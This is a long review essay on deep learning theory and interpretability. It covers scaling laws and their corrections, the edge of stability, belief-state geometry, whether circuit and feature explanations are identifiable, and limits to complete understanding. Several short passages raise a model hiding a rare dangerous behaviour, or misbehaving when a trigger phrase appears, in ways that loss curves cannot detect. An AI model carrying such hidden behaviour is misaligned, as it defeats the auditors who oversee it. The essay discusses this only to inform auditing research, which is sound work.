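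A scaling law predicts a model's loss from its size, the amount of text it trains on, or the computing power used. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained transformers with between 768 and 1.5 billion weights on up to 23 billion tokens. When text was plentiful, the loss L depended on the number of weights N as

L = (8.8 × 10¹³ ÷ N)^0.076

Doubling the number of weights multiplies the loss by 2^−0.076, or about 0.95, whatever the model's size. Kaplan and colleagues saw no departure from the trend at the largest sizes, though they noted that it must flatten out before the loss reaches zero. They also wrote that the large constant depends on the vocabulary and has no fundamental meaning.

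*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) fits a different formula to more than 400 models. People usually call it the Chinchilla law, after a model that Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained to test their results:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here D is the number of training tokens. E is the irreducible loss, which remains at any model size because nobody can predict text perfectly. A/N^α is the extra loss from having only N weights, and B/D^β is the extra loss from training on only D tokens. Training takes about 6ND arithmetic operations, so the formula also gives the best way to divide a fixed number of operations between a bigger model and more text.

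The two studies gave conflicting advice about that division. With ten times the computing power, Kaplan and colleagues would have made the model 5.4 times larger and used 1.9 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues would have increased both by a factor of 3.2. Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, traced much of the disagreement to Kaplan and colleagues leaving the embeddings out of their count of weights. Embeddings make up half of a model with about 20 million weights but very little of a large one. When Pearce and Song simulated the Chinchilla law at the model sizes in the 2020 study and left out the embeddings, they nearly reproduced its result. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024) reproduces the 2020 result with real training runs. According to the literature summary in *Logarithmic-time Schedules for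 Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026), the other causes include how researchers tuned the training algorithm.

The constants in the Chinchilla law also needed correcting. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered data on 240 of the models from a published chart, reading each model's loss from the colour of its point. They fitted the same formula and got different constants:

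| | Original fit | Corrected fit (standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| E | 1.693 | 1.817 (0.03) |
| A | 406.4 | 482.0 (125) |
| α | 0.339 | 0.348 (0.02) |
| B | 410.7 | 2,085 (1,293) |
| β | 0.285 | 0.366 (0.02) |
| Best number of tokens per weight | about 70 | about 20 |

Hoffmann and colleagues had averaged the errors over the models instead of adding them up, which made them so small that the fitting program stopped too early. This also made their error margins implausibly narrow, and Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that such margins would have required about 600,000 training runs. Chinchilla was still trained on about 20 tokens per weight, as the corrected fit recommends, because Hoffmann and colleagues had chosen that ratio by two other methods.

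The correction matters less for predicting the loss than for interpreting the constants. For a model with 70 billion weights and 1.4 trillion training tokens, the original fit gives a loss of 1.92 and the corrected one 1.97. But the original constants imply that further training could remove 0.23 of this loss, while the corrected ones imply only 0.16. Two versions of a law can therefore make similar predictions but give quite different estimates of the remaining room for improvement.

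Researchers have continued to correct the Chinchilla results, but the broad result has held up well. The most common way to find the best model size is to train several models on the same budget and fit a parabola to their losses. Czech, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2*, showed that this goes wrong even on perfect data if α and β differ, because the true curve is then lopsided and the parabola's lowest point misses the real optimum. Using the published data for Llama 3, they estimated that the method recommended about 60% too much text, at a cost of 6.5% of the training budget, or $1.4 million. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, found that the reported sizes of the original models were ambiguous by up to 15.2%, but that the ratio of 20 tokens per weight held under every interpretation.

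The best evidence for scaling laws is that they predict results in advance. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* reports that OpenAI fitted such a law to models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computing power and used it to predict GPT-4's final loss accurately. No circuit or list of features has supported a prediction over a comparable range. However, *Not-Just-Scaling Laws* (2025) points out that researchers usually measure these laws with the architecture and training data held fixed, and that the formula may change when those do.

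Nobody yet knows why the loss follows a power law or what determines the exponents. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) describes a popular suggestion, that the power laws come from power laws already present in the data, such as the one relating a word's frequency to its rank. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) tries to calculate the exponent for text in this way:

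1. A model predicts the next token better when it can use more of the preceding text. If it can use the last n tokens, the avoidable part of its loss is proportional to n^−γ.
2. To learn how tokens n places apart are related, it needs an amount of training text proportional to n^2δ, because those relationships get weaker with distance.
3. With D tokens of training text it can therefore use about D^(1/2δ) tokens of context, which leaves an avoidable loss proportional to D^(−γ/2δ).

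The exponent should then be γ/2δ, with no parameters left to fit. The paper reports the expected kind of decay in GPT-2-style transformers trained on Wikipedia articles. But it gets γ from the loss of the model trained on the most text, so it does not yet predict the exponent from the text alone. Simon and colleagues regard such work as progress, and list predicting exponents in advance among ten open problems they expect a theory to solve within a decade.

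### The edge of stability

The edge of stability is a law about the path the weights take during training. Sharpness is how strongly the loss curves upward around the current weights in the direction where it curves most, which is the largest eigenvalue of the loss's matrix of second derivatives. The step size, usually written η, sets how far the weights move at each step.

Suppose the loss is ½Sx², a simple valley with sharpness S, where x is the distance from the bottom. The slope is Sx, so one training step changes x to

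x − ηSx = (1 − ηS)x

With a step size of 0.01 and a sharpness of 150, each step multiplies x by −0.5, so the weights jump from one side of the valley to the other but get closer to the bottom each time. If the sharpness is 250, each step multiplies x by −1.5, and the weights jump further away each time. The boundary is at ηS = 2, or a sharpness of 2/η, which is 200 for this step size.

Classical theory therefore recommends keeping the sharpness below 2/η. Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, found that neural networks don't stay below this limit. They trained a small image classifier with a step size of 0.01, using all the training images at every step. The sharpness rose steadily until it reached 200, which is 2/η for that step size. The weights then began to oscillate more and more widely, and after about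 215 more steps the loss jumped. The loss then resumed its fall, with frequent small rises, while the sharpness stayed at or just above 200.

In another run they used a step size of 2/200 until the sharpness had settled, then cut it to 2/300. The sharpness immediately began rising again and stopped near the new limit of 300. They got similar results with several architectures, and with training methods that use momentum, where the limit has a different formula. Training with steps small enough to avoid the limit was possible but slow, in one case taking 3,700 steps instead of 1,000.

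Later work explained why the sharpness stops at 2/η. Simon and colleagues credit the most general account to Damian and colleagues. In the valley above, suppose that S varies along the valley floor. The loss ½Sx² is then lower where S is lower, which pushes the weights towards flatter places, and the push grows with x². When the sharpness passes the limit, the swings grow, and the stronger push moves the weights to a flatter part of the valley, where the swings die down. The sharpness then starts to rise again. Cohen and Damian (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, averaged out the swings and derived an equation for the smooth path that remains. The equation predicted with high numerical accuracy the long-run course of training in ordinary networks.

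Nobody has a comparable explanation of why the sharpness rises, except in networks without nonlinear steps. The law also has a restricted range. Cohen and colleagues saw the sharpness rise less in wide or shallow networks and on easy tasks. With the loss function that language models use, it typically dropped at the end of training.

Most importantly, engineers almost always train on small random batches rather than all the data at every step, and the sharpness then stays below 2/η. Andreyev and Beneventano (2024), in *Edge of Stochastic Stability*, found that a different quantity settles at 2/η in that case, namely the average curvature of each batch's own loss in the direction that the batch pushes the weights. *SGD at the Edge of Stability* (2026) offers an explanation of why the ordinary sharpness settles lower, and *A Journey to the Edge of Stability* (2026) adds a correction factor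 that depends on the training algorithm. Researchers have so far preserved the law by changing the quantity it describes. This is normal for an empirical law, but it means the simple formula describes a kind of training that hardly anyone uses.

### The geometry of belief states

Scaling laws and the edge of stability concern the loss, not what a network represents. One law that does describe representations applies to classifiers late in training. In the last hidden layer, the activations for each class gather tightly around one point, and the points for different classes become equally far apart. This arrangement would be the same whatever the classes were.

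Adam Shai and colleagues reported a more specific prediction in 2024, for transformers trained on sequences from simple random processes. Imagine a machine with three hidden states, 1, 2 and 3. In each state it prints that state's own letter (A, B or C) 80% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. After each letter it stays in the same state with probability 90% and moves to each of the others with probability 5%. An observer who sees only the letters cannot know the state, but can calculate its probabilities:

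| Letters seen so far | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| A | 73.0% | 13.5% | 13.5% |
| A, B | 36.9% | 52.2% | 10.9% |

Each row is a belief state, which contains everything in the past letters that helps to predict the future ones. Since the three probabilities add up to one, each belief state corresponds to a point in a triangle, where each corner represents certainty about one state. The points for all possible sequences form a pattern, which for some processes is a fractal. Anyone who knows how the machine works can draw this pattern without looking at a neural network.

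Shai and colleagues trained small transformers to predict the next letter from such processes, then looked for a linear map from the activations to the triangle. The mapped activations reproduced the predicted fractal pattern. The activations also distinguished some sequences that give the same prediction for the next letter but different predictions for later ones, although training rewarded only next-letter prediction.

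Of the three laws, this one comes closest to what interpretability researchers want, because it predicts both what a network represents and what the representation means. It also has the narrowest range, because the prediction needs a full description of the process that generated the data, and nobody has one for English. The modular addition results have the same limit, since researchers there already knew what formula to look for. Even for the simple processes, the pattern shows what information the activations hold but not how the attention heads and neurons compute it.

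### Singular learning theory

Singular learning theory, which the statistician Sumio Watanabe developed, adds an account of why training might proceed in stages. It compares regions of possible weights by a score:

score = n × (loss in the region) + λ ln n

Here n is the number of training examples, and λ, the learning coefficient, measures how precisely the weights must be set to achieve that loss. An ideal statistical learner favours the region with the lowest score. Suppose one region has a loss of 0.50 and a λ of 10, and another has a loss of 0.49 and a λ of 50. The learner prefers the simpler region until n reaches about 43,000, then switches abruptly to the more accurate one. Some interpretability researchers hope to use such transitions to find when a network acquires a new mechanism, and so where to look for it. Simon and colleagues see this programme as sharing their goal but using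 different tools. The programme's main weakness is that the formula describes an ideal learner with a lot of data, while real networks learn by taking small steps that reduce the loss and may never reach the region with the lowest score.

### Objections to the programme

Simon and colleagues answer several common objections, including that able people have looked for a theory of deep learning for decades without finding one. They reply that networks worth measuring are recent, that researchers from physics, neuroscience and elsewhere have joined the search, and that most sciences took decades to mature. These are good reasons to keep looking, but they aren't evidence that such a theory exists, whereas the laws themselves are.

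Another objection is that theorists understand only primitive networks and are far from understanding large language models. Simon and colleagues largely agree. They expect a theory of language models to take considerable time, and for now they point to "local theories" of parts of the learning process, such as the rule for choosing learning rates. This is a reasonable defence of the research, but a theory of learning rates doesn't describe any particular chatbot, so it is less reassuring to anyone who wants to know whether one is safe.

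Others object that researchers need a theory of data, not of networks. Simon and colleagues answer that both are necessary. The belief-state results support this answer, since the prediction came entirely from the structure of the data, but researchers still had to show that transformers learn that structure.

Another objection is that AI systems will work out the theory before people do. Simon and colleagues think breakthroughs are more likely to come from people working with AI. They add that human oversight of AI requires a theory people can understand, unless one trusts the systems to oversee themselves. ARC, by contrast, would accept an explanation that only an algorithm can use.

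### One rare behaviour of one model

Scaling laws and the edge of stability describe averages, so they can miss a rare but important behaviour. Suppose a model fails badly on one token in a million, giving the right token a probability of 1% instead of 99%. Its loss on that token rises by about 4.6, which raises its average loss by 0.0000046. The standard error of E in the corrected Chinchilla law is about 6,500 times larger than that increase. A model with a hidden dangerous behaviour and one without it could therefore have the same number of weights, the same amount of training text and losses too close for researchers to tell apart.

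Even a more precise scaling law couldn't distinguish between two models with the same N and D, because it makes the same prediction for both. The edge of stability likewise puts both models at the same sharpness. Simon and colleagues say they prefer accurate predictions about the average case to guarantees about the worst case. By contrast, ARC tries to estimate how often one particular trained model will do something rare.

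A law could still help with rare behaviour if it predicted when networks learn uncommon things. The calculation of scaling exponents includes such a law, which gives the amount of text a model needs before it can learn relationships over a certain distance. A similar law might predict how often an example of deception has to appear in the training text before a model of a given size learns to imitate it. That would help in choosing training data, but it would not show whether a finished model had learned the behaviour, which is what an auditor wants to find out.

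### Laws, meaning and mechanisms

Simon and colleagues also accept that learning mechanics cannot explain on its own what a network's features mean. They give the example of a function that distinguishes cats from dogs by pixel values. People use neural networks because such functions are hard to write down, and a theory made of simple equations has the same difficulty. They therefore compare their theory to physics and mechanistic interpretability to biology. Interpretability connects learning mechanics to a third level, which they call psychology and which covers a model's capabilities, personality and goals.

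The laws also fall outside Ayonrinde and Jaburi's strict definition of a mechanistic explanation, which requires an unbroken chain of causes from a network's input to its output. "The loss fell because the model had four times the computing power" may be true, and the Chinchilla law predicts by how much, but it contains no such chain. Zhao (2026) likewise writes in *From Approximation to Emergence* that a scaling law may summarise behaviour without giving a complete causal mechanism. The explanation of the edge of stability does have causal steps, namely rising sharpness, growing swings, and a push towards flatter regions of the loss, but they explain how the weights reached their values, not how the finished network uses them to choose "Mary" over "John".

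Simon and colleagues argue that learning mechanics and mechanistic interpretability need each other, though they do not claim that their laws are mechanistic explanations. Interpretability researchers assume, for instance, that features correspond to directions, that only a few features are relevant to any one input, and that circuits sit in identifiable parts of a network. Theorists could use learning mechanics to derive these assumptions from the rules of training, or to show where they fail. They could also use it to explain why a mechanism formed, and Simon and colleagues hope it will do for networks what evolution does for biology. Interpretability researchers, in turn, give theorists specific things to explain.

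Modular addition shows how this can work. Nanda and colleagues found the circles and frequencies by reverse-engineering a trained network, and theorists then began to work out why training produces them. In the account by He and colleagues, the strongest frequency in each neuron outgrows the others during training. This is a small piece of learning mechanics, and it explains something that the description of the finished circuit left out.

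In work on larger models, though, theorists have so far benefited more than interpretability researchers. Simon and colleagues cite several interpretability discoveries, including induction heads, that have led to new mathematical work. Most of what theorists could offer in return is still on the paper's list of open problems, which includes defining a feature precisely and finding out whether training favours simple functions in some exact sense. Such a preference might explain why sparse features and circuits appear.

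## Whether a network has one correct explanation

Defining a feature precisely is an open problem for learning mechanics. A better definition may not be enough, because several conflicting lists of features, or several conflicting circuits, can fit the same network equally well. A researcher who tries to give the complete account of a network assumes there is only one. If there are thousands, two teams could each produce a complete account and contradict each other.

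### Identifiability

Statisticians call a model identifiable if, under its assumptions, enough data would determine a single value for each of its unknown quantities. Suppose a shop sells cups and saucers only in pairs, and its receipts show a price of 5 per pair. The cup may cost 3 and the saucer 2, or the cup 4 and the saucer 1, and more receipts won't settle which. Assuming that the two cost the same would give a price of 2.5 each, but we could trust that answer only as far as we trusted the assumption.

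Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether explanations of neural networks are identifiable, meaning that exactly one passes the tests researchers use to judge them. Two explanations can differ without conflicting, for instance when one goes neuron by neuron and the other gives a broad outline. Méloux and colleagues counted two explanations as conflicting only if they address the same behaviour and simplify the network in the same way, but describe different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network.

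### An exhaustive search of a tiny network

Their main example is a network with two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output. It computes "exclusive or" (XOR), which is 1 if exactly one of the inputs is 1. The network is so small that they could try every possible circuit.

They began with the strategy Wang and colleagues had used on GPT-2 small, which is to find a circuit and then work out what its parts do. They ran every subnetwork with the rest of the network deleted and kept the 85 that always gave the right answer. They then tried to read each neuron in these circuits as a simple logic gate, such as AND or OR. Each circuit allowed about 536 consistent readings on average, for a total of about 45,500 explanations.

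The other strategy starts from an algorithm and looks for a part of the network that might be running it. XOR can be built from simpler gates in many ways, and Méloux and colleagues tested two of them. Method 1 checks that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. Method 2 checks whether A is 1 and B is 0, or B is 1 and A is 0.

| A | B | Method 1: A or B | Method 1: not both | Method 2: A without B | Method 2: B without A | XOR |
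|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The test for whether a network runs one of these methods comes from causal abstraction, a theory of when a simple algorithm is a legitimate summary of a more detailed system. The researcher matches each variable in the algorithm to some of the network's activations, then changes both and compares the effects. For Method 1, one such test goes like this:

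1. Run the network on the inputs 0 and 0. "A or B" is 0, "not both" is 1, and the output is 0.
2. Run it on 0 and 1, where "A or B" is 1, and record the activations that supposedly hold this variable.
3. Repeat the first run, but put the recorded activations in.
4. In the algorithm, "A or B" is now 1 and "not both" is still 1, so the output should change to 1. Check whether the network's output does too.

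Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps that have the result the algorithm predicts. Causal scrubbing also swaps activations, but it makes only the swaps that should not hurt the network's performance. Méloux and colleagues found 159 ways of matching one or other of the two algorithms to the network with an interchange intervention accuracy of 100%. Each algorithm had at least one such match, so by this test the network runs both.

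They then repeated the searches on networks with two to five neurons in each hidden layer. The median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when they started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when they started from algorithms. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one match with an algorithm, and none had exactly one reading of a circuit. The counts from circuits are too low, because the searches included only circuits that left out at least 30% of the network.

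Training a network to compute several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, though the effect levelled off after four gates. A large language model also has to use its parts for many purposes, which might limit the number of explanations it allows, but that number also tends to grow with network size. Méloux and colleagues trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and its last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. They acknowledge that these networks are very different from a language model, but argue that anyone who thinks the problem disappears at scale should show why.

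### Redundant parts and rival circuits

Some of this plurality comes from weak tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives the example of a network that copies a single input, 0 or 1, to two internal nodes, A and B, and outputs 1 if either node is 1. If a circuit only has to give the right output with everything else set to zero, then A, B, and the two together all pass. Preferring the smallest circuit doesn't settle the choice, because A and B are the same size.

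Removing one node at a time helps, for the same reason as in Wang and colleagues' completeness test. Only the circuit with both nodes behaves like the network in every case. Circuits that seem to be competing explanations may therefore be parts of one longer explanation. In larger networks, redundant routes may operate only in some contexts, and researchers do not yet know which removals would be enough to expose them.

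*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) also gives a reason to expect many circuits in large models. It proves that several circuits with little overlap can closely reproduce the same behaviour. Suppose four connections add 5, 2, 3 and 4 to the score of the right answer. The first two add 7 in total, and so do the last two, although the pairs share no connections. A large model has so many possible sets of connections that some with little overlap will inevitably have nearly equal totals. If the right answer leads by a wide enough margin, the small difference between totals doesn't change the prediction.

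*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) searched for alternative circuits in pre-trained language models from three families by testing every subset of a chosen group of neurons. Alternatives were common when the model was unsure of its answer and less common when it was confident. This is the reverse of what the proof might suggest, since a wide margin allows larger differences between circuits. The two results may not conflict, because the proof concerns connections throughout a model and the experiment tested only one group of neurons.

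The choice between alternative circuits is unimportant if they do the same thing. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) cites work in which circuits with different structures carried out the same computation, but its own measurements showed that its alternative circuits were not functionally interchangeable.

### Matching any algorithm to any network

The search for algorithms in the XOR network matched variables to sets of neurons. In larger models, a concept may be spread over many neurons, so researchers usually first apply an alignment map, a reversible function that turns a layer's activations into an equal number of new quantities. They match the algorithm's variables to those quantities. To test the match, they convert the activations, swap some of the new quantities, and convert back. The map is nearly always linear, which assumes that each variable corresponds to a set of directions.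 The theory of causal abstraction doesn't require a linear map.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without such a restriction, every algorithm for a task matches every network that performs the task, given a few conditions. The theorem covers swaps in which the new values come from running the network on other inputs, which are the swaps that researchers make in practice. It has five assumptions:

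- The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as texts can.
- Different inputs always produce different activations, at every layer.
- At every layer, some setting of the activations produces each possible output.
- The network has enough layers and neurons to fit the algorithm's steps in order.
- The network gives the right answers for the task.

The result depends mainly on the second and third assumptions. If every input produces different activations, a complicated enough map can recover the input from them and calculate whatever value the algorithm would have at that stage. After the swap, the map has to convert back to activations that make the rest of the network give the answer the algorithm predicts, and the third assumption guarantees that such activations exist. Because the map itself carries out the algorithm, the match is perfect regardless of what the network computes.

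Sutter and colleagues consider these assumptions reasonable. They show that the second is almost certainly true of transformers with random weights, if one ignores numerical rounding. The third can fail in theory, because the last step of some models makes certain outputs unreachable, but this seems rare in practice.

They also trained alignment maps on language models with between 31 million and 410 million weights. The task was the Mary-and-John one, and the algorithm's single internal variable recorded whether the two names came in the order "A and B … A gave to" or "A and B … B gave to". The swaps were supposed to show how a model solves a problem, but a non-linear map achieved 100% interchange accuracy on models with random weights, which cannot do the task.

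A linear map gave more sensible results. In the model with 410 million weights, which began to learn the task around training step 3,000, the map's accuracy rose roughly in line with the model's. Many researchers would take this as evidence that the model represents the variable linearly. Sutter and colleagues are inclined to agree but say they can't justify it formally. The linear map also sometimes scored higher than the model, so it may have learned part of the task too.

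The perfect scores did not extend to test sentences with names that had not appeared while the map was being trained, where accuracy was low. The theorem shows only that a perfect map exists, and finding one that works on new inputs is much harder. Even so, the test is uninformative if researchers allow any map, but if they allow only linear maps, they may miss variables stored nonlinearly. There is growing evidence that networks store some variables this way. Earlier researchers who worked on probes, small models trained to read a property from activations, faced the same trade-off between a map's accuracy and its complexity and never resolved it.

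A linear restriction avoids the empty result but does not guarantee that the result is unique. Méloux and colleagues used a stricter restriction, matching variables only to sets of neurons, and still found 159 perfect matches.

### Giraffes and furriness

Lucius Bushnaq raises the same question about features in a comment on the dialogue between Greenblatt and colleagues, where he imagines a network that draws animals. The network's second half draws each animal from fifty measurements, such as furriness, but an autoencoder trained on that half might find the features "giraffe" and "elephant" instead.

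Training penalises the autoencoder for having many directions active at once. If its directions stood for the fifty measurements, almost all of them would be active for every drawing, whereas with one direction per animal, a single active direction would be enough. A larger dictionary might have a direction for "fat giraffe". No step of the drawing depends on whether the animal is a giraffe, but a reviewer would find these directions easy to name and might conclude that the network has packed hundreds of animal concepts into a small space.

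Bushnaq argues more generally that the variables a good algorithm uses are often not sparse. Temperature and volume are useful for describing a gas partly because they vary independently and are both always relevant. "Giraffe" and "elephant" carry overlapping information, since when one is active the other is not. A researcher could distinguish a description based on measurements from one based on a list of animals by setting the measurements to suit a unicorn, because the list gives no way to predict the resulting drawing.

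The commenter nostalgebraist replied that a language model, unlike this network, does roughly one of a vast number of tasks at a time. It might need an animal's height in one text and the mood of a Latin verb in another. Separate variables for every task would far outnumber the model's activations, and the variables for any one task would be sparse across all text, even if they were all active together whenever that task came up.

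On this view, a small autoencoder may use fifty directions for the measurements instead of a thousand for single animals, because that leaves room for other tasks. This part of the reply depends on the dictionary being small compared with the number of tasks. Larger dictionaries have more room, so they should be more likely to include directions for single animals, such as the giraffe in Bushnaq's example.

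Sam Marks, another commenter, tested a related worry, that autoencoders find patterns in the text rather than in the network. He and his collaborators trained autoencoders on a small language model and on a copy with random weights. Most features from the random copy were active on more than a tenth of all tokens, with no obvious pattern, and the most interesting ones responded only to particular tokens. The features from the trained model looked much better, so they must depend partly on what the model has learned. But the animal network was also trained, so this result doesn't show that a model uses the features an autoencoder finds in its calculations.

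### The same model in dictionaries of different sizes

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025), Leask, Bussmann and colleagues tested whether autoencoders find one correct set of features. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique and complete and its units do not divide into smaller ones. They compared eight autoencoders trained on the same layer of GPT-2 small, with dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 directions, and two trained on a newer model, Gemma 2 2B.

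Two dictionaries can be compared by adding directions from the larger dictionary to the smaller, one at a time. If the approximation of the activations improves, the new direction carries information that the smaller dictionary lacks. If it gets worse, the smaller dictionary already has something similar, and that information is counted twice. New information usually came from directions that pointed well away from every direction in the smaller dictionary. When the two smallest dictionaries were compared, 657 of the larger one's 1,536 directions were of this kind, including one for the phrase "make sure", so the smaller dictionary was incomplete.

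Larger dictionaries added missing directions, but they also changed others, so researchers can't simply keep increasing the size until nothing is left to add. Some directions split a broad feature into narrower ones, and others merged several features into one. Leask and colleagues explain the merging with coloured shapes. A dictionary with three colours and three shapes needs two active directions for a blue square. A dictionary with nine directions, one for each combination, needs only one, so the sparsity penalty favours it even though it contains no new information. Bushnaq's network would produce a "fat giraffe" direction for the same reason.

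To see whether this happens in practice, they trained a second autoencoder on the 49,152 directions in a dictionary, to break each direction into a few parts. The direction for Einstein split into scientists, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity, and words that start with a capital E. A language model given only descriptions of a direction's parts picked that direction from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The parts also resembled the directions in smaller dictionaries trained on the model itself.

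The parts accounted for only 55% of the variation in the directions, so "Einstein" may contain something they leave out. Leask and colleagues also studied only two models and no very large dictionaries, and they are unsure whether canonical units exist. Their results are still strong evidence that making an autoencoder bigger will not find such units. Researchers can't settle the choice of dictionary by the fraction of loss recovered either. It rose with dictionary size, from 91.5% to 98.0% in GPT-2 small, so choosing by it would favour the largest dictionaries, where merged features are most common. Leask and colleagues advise researchers to try several sizes and use whichever suits the task.

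### The argument that there is one explanation

Ayonrinde and Jaburi hold that a network contains a single explanation of its own behaviour. They call it the ur-explanation, an idealised account of how the network gets from its inputs to its outputs using the structures it learned in training. They define explanatory faithfulness as how closely a researcher's explanation matches the ur-explanation.

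Ayonrinde and Jaburi defend this with the no-miracles argument, which the philosopher Hilary Putnam used to support scientific realism. Physics accurately predicts things nobody had observed before. This would be a miracle if its theories were far from the truth, so they are probably roughly true, and things like electrons probably exist. Ayonrinde and Jaburi first apply the argument to networks. A network's success on new inputs would be a miracle if its internal representations corresponded to nothing in the world. They then apply it to explanations of networks. If an explanation correctly predicts the activations at every layer, and those activations respond to interventions as representations should, it would be a strange coincidence if the explanation were not close to the ur-explanation. They suggest Nanda and colleagues' account of modular addition as an example of such an explanation.

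This argument is a good reason to believe that networks contain structure and that a very successful explanation has captured some of it, but it does not show that only one explanation can succeed. Ayonrinde and Jaburi assert uniqueness in one sentence after the argument and do not derive it. Both methods of computing XOR passed the same test perfectly, so the argument would support both. Méloux and colleagues add an example from physics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics describe different underlying entities but make identical predictions. Even for the modular addition account, which did well at every layer, researchers have disagreed about whether the attention heads or the neurons do most of the multiplying.

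Researchers can read every weight and activation in a network and carry out any intervention they like. If two explanations agree on the result of every possible experiment on the network, it is hard to say what hidden fact could make one right and the other wrong. A defender of uniqueness could reply that a single correct explanation may exist even if no test can pick it out, but this reply faces the same difficulty.

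### Conflicts and conventions

Whether a network with several explanations can still have a complete one depends on what the explanations disagree about. Some differ only in their level of description. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) points out that every circuit is trivially an interpretation of itself, and that choosing a different level of abstraction gives a different interpretation, so interpretations can't be unique. This is no more troubling than having maps at several scales. The scope, precision and audience that a researcher specifies largely determine which level to use.

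Other explanations may predict the same result for every possible experiment but divide the calculation into different variables. A sailor can give a ship's position by latitude and longitude or by distance and bearing from a port, and both are equally correct. In such cases researchers need only agree on a convention, because a complete account in one set of variables can be translated into the other.

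The remaining cases are real conflicts, in which two explanations agree on everything the researchers tested but disagree about something they didn't test. The list of animals and the fifty measurements both fit the drawings seen in training, but only one of them can predict the unicorn. One explanation is wrong about the network, so no convention can settle the conflict. These are also the cases that matter most to someone checking a model for dangerous behaviour, because that behaviour may appear only on inputs nobody has tried.

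Researchers have proposed further requirements that might leave fewer candidates. The most obvious is to prefer the simplest explanation, but in experiments by Méloux and colleagues, this still left more than one. They also doubt that an explanation should be rejected for having one more neuron than an entirely different one. They see more promise in the full form of causal abstraction, which requires an explanation to account for all of the network's states and to give a causal reason for leaving anything out. That would rule out a circuit that ignores a redundant route.

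The results of Sutter and colleagues suggest limiting the complexity of the map and requiring it to work on inputs unlike those used to find it, such as sentences with new names. The second requirement is safer because it tests the explanation. A limit on complexity is an assumption about how networks store information, and it can produce a single answer that is wrong.

Méloux and colleagues also consider giving up uniqueness and accepting any explanation that lets people predict and control the network. That would be enough for many purposes, but it wouldn't resolve real conflicts between explanations, because two explanations can predict equally well on every input tried so far and still make different predictions about the next one.

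## Arguments that a complete account is out of reach

One obstacle to a complete account of a network is having too many candidate explanations. Some critics think nobody will ever have even one for a large network. Their arguments concern the detail a network stores, the computation needed to find its circuits, the concepts it uses, and the research results so far.

These arguments support conclusions of different strengths. A complete account is impossible if its audience could not get one with any amount of time, money or computing power. Finding one is intractable in general if no efficient method works for every network, though an efficient method might still work for the networks people use. It is too expensive in practice if researchers know how to do it but nobody will pay for the work. Costs can fall, so high cost is weak evidence that a complete account is impossible.

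### The detail of the world

Lillicrap and Kording (2019) begin *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* by observing that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, and that students learn to understand such code in an ordinary course. But after training, the same network consists of millions of weights, and nobody can say how it tells a cat from a dog.

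Lillicrap and Kording explain the contrast by how far each thing can be compressed. There are 255,168 possible games of tic-tac-toe, but a player who follows three rules never loses. People have written instruction books for Go for centuries without finding such a list. Any short list of rules for Go leaves out many others that would each improve the player's game a little. They think that recognising objects is like Go, because the world is full of particulars. Adults know that balloons are made of rubber or foil, that clowns often carry them, and that a famous song mentions red ones, and no general principle supplies these facts.

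Their argument against a complete account has four premises:

1. A network that matches people on many tasks has to store a great deal of information about the world.
2. Most of this information follows no rule, so nobody can state it briefly.
3. An account that could stand in for the network would have to contain the information.
4. A person can only understand a short account.

If all four are true, no person can understand a complete account of such a network.

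The amount of information is hard to dispute. Lillicrap and Kording cite an estimate that people recognise about 30,000 categories of object. At only 100 bytes per category, that comes to 3 megabytes, or roughly five 300-page books. At a megabyte each, which they consider possible, it comes to 50,000 books.

The claim that most of it follows no rule is plausible but hard to measure. Lillicrap and Kording accept that scientists can model simple parts of the world well, such as the reflex that keeps the eyes steady when the head turns. For complicated parts, they cite as evidence that researchers had not readily compressed image classifiers below about 100,000 parameters, and that the compressed networks were no easier to read. These results may partly reflect the limits of compression methods in 2019.

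The third premise is weaker, because an account can explain how a network stores and retrieves facts without listing them. Lillicrap and Kording similarly separate compact principles from incompressible data, though they apply the division to how a network learns. Applied to a trained language model, it would give a mechanism for recalling capital cities and a table of capitals that nobody needs to memorise. But an auditor may care about the table's contents. If a model has learned to misbehave when it reads a particular phrase, that phrase could be a single entry in such a table.

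The last premise is true of what one person can hold in mind at once, but people also understand things with the help of documents and colleagues. A discussion under Leo Gao's December 2025 post, *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, shows how much this helps. A commenter asked what "full" meant in "full understanding" and considered three possible answers.

The most demanding standard for a finished explanation is that a person could answer any question about an AI system without passing the question to another system. The commenter thought this unattainable because reality is very detailed, AI systems inherit much of that detail, and no person can hold all of it.

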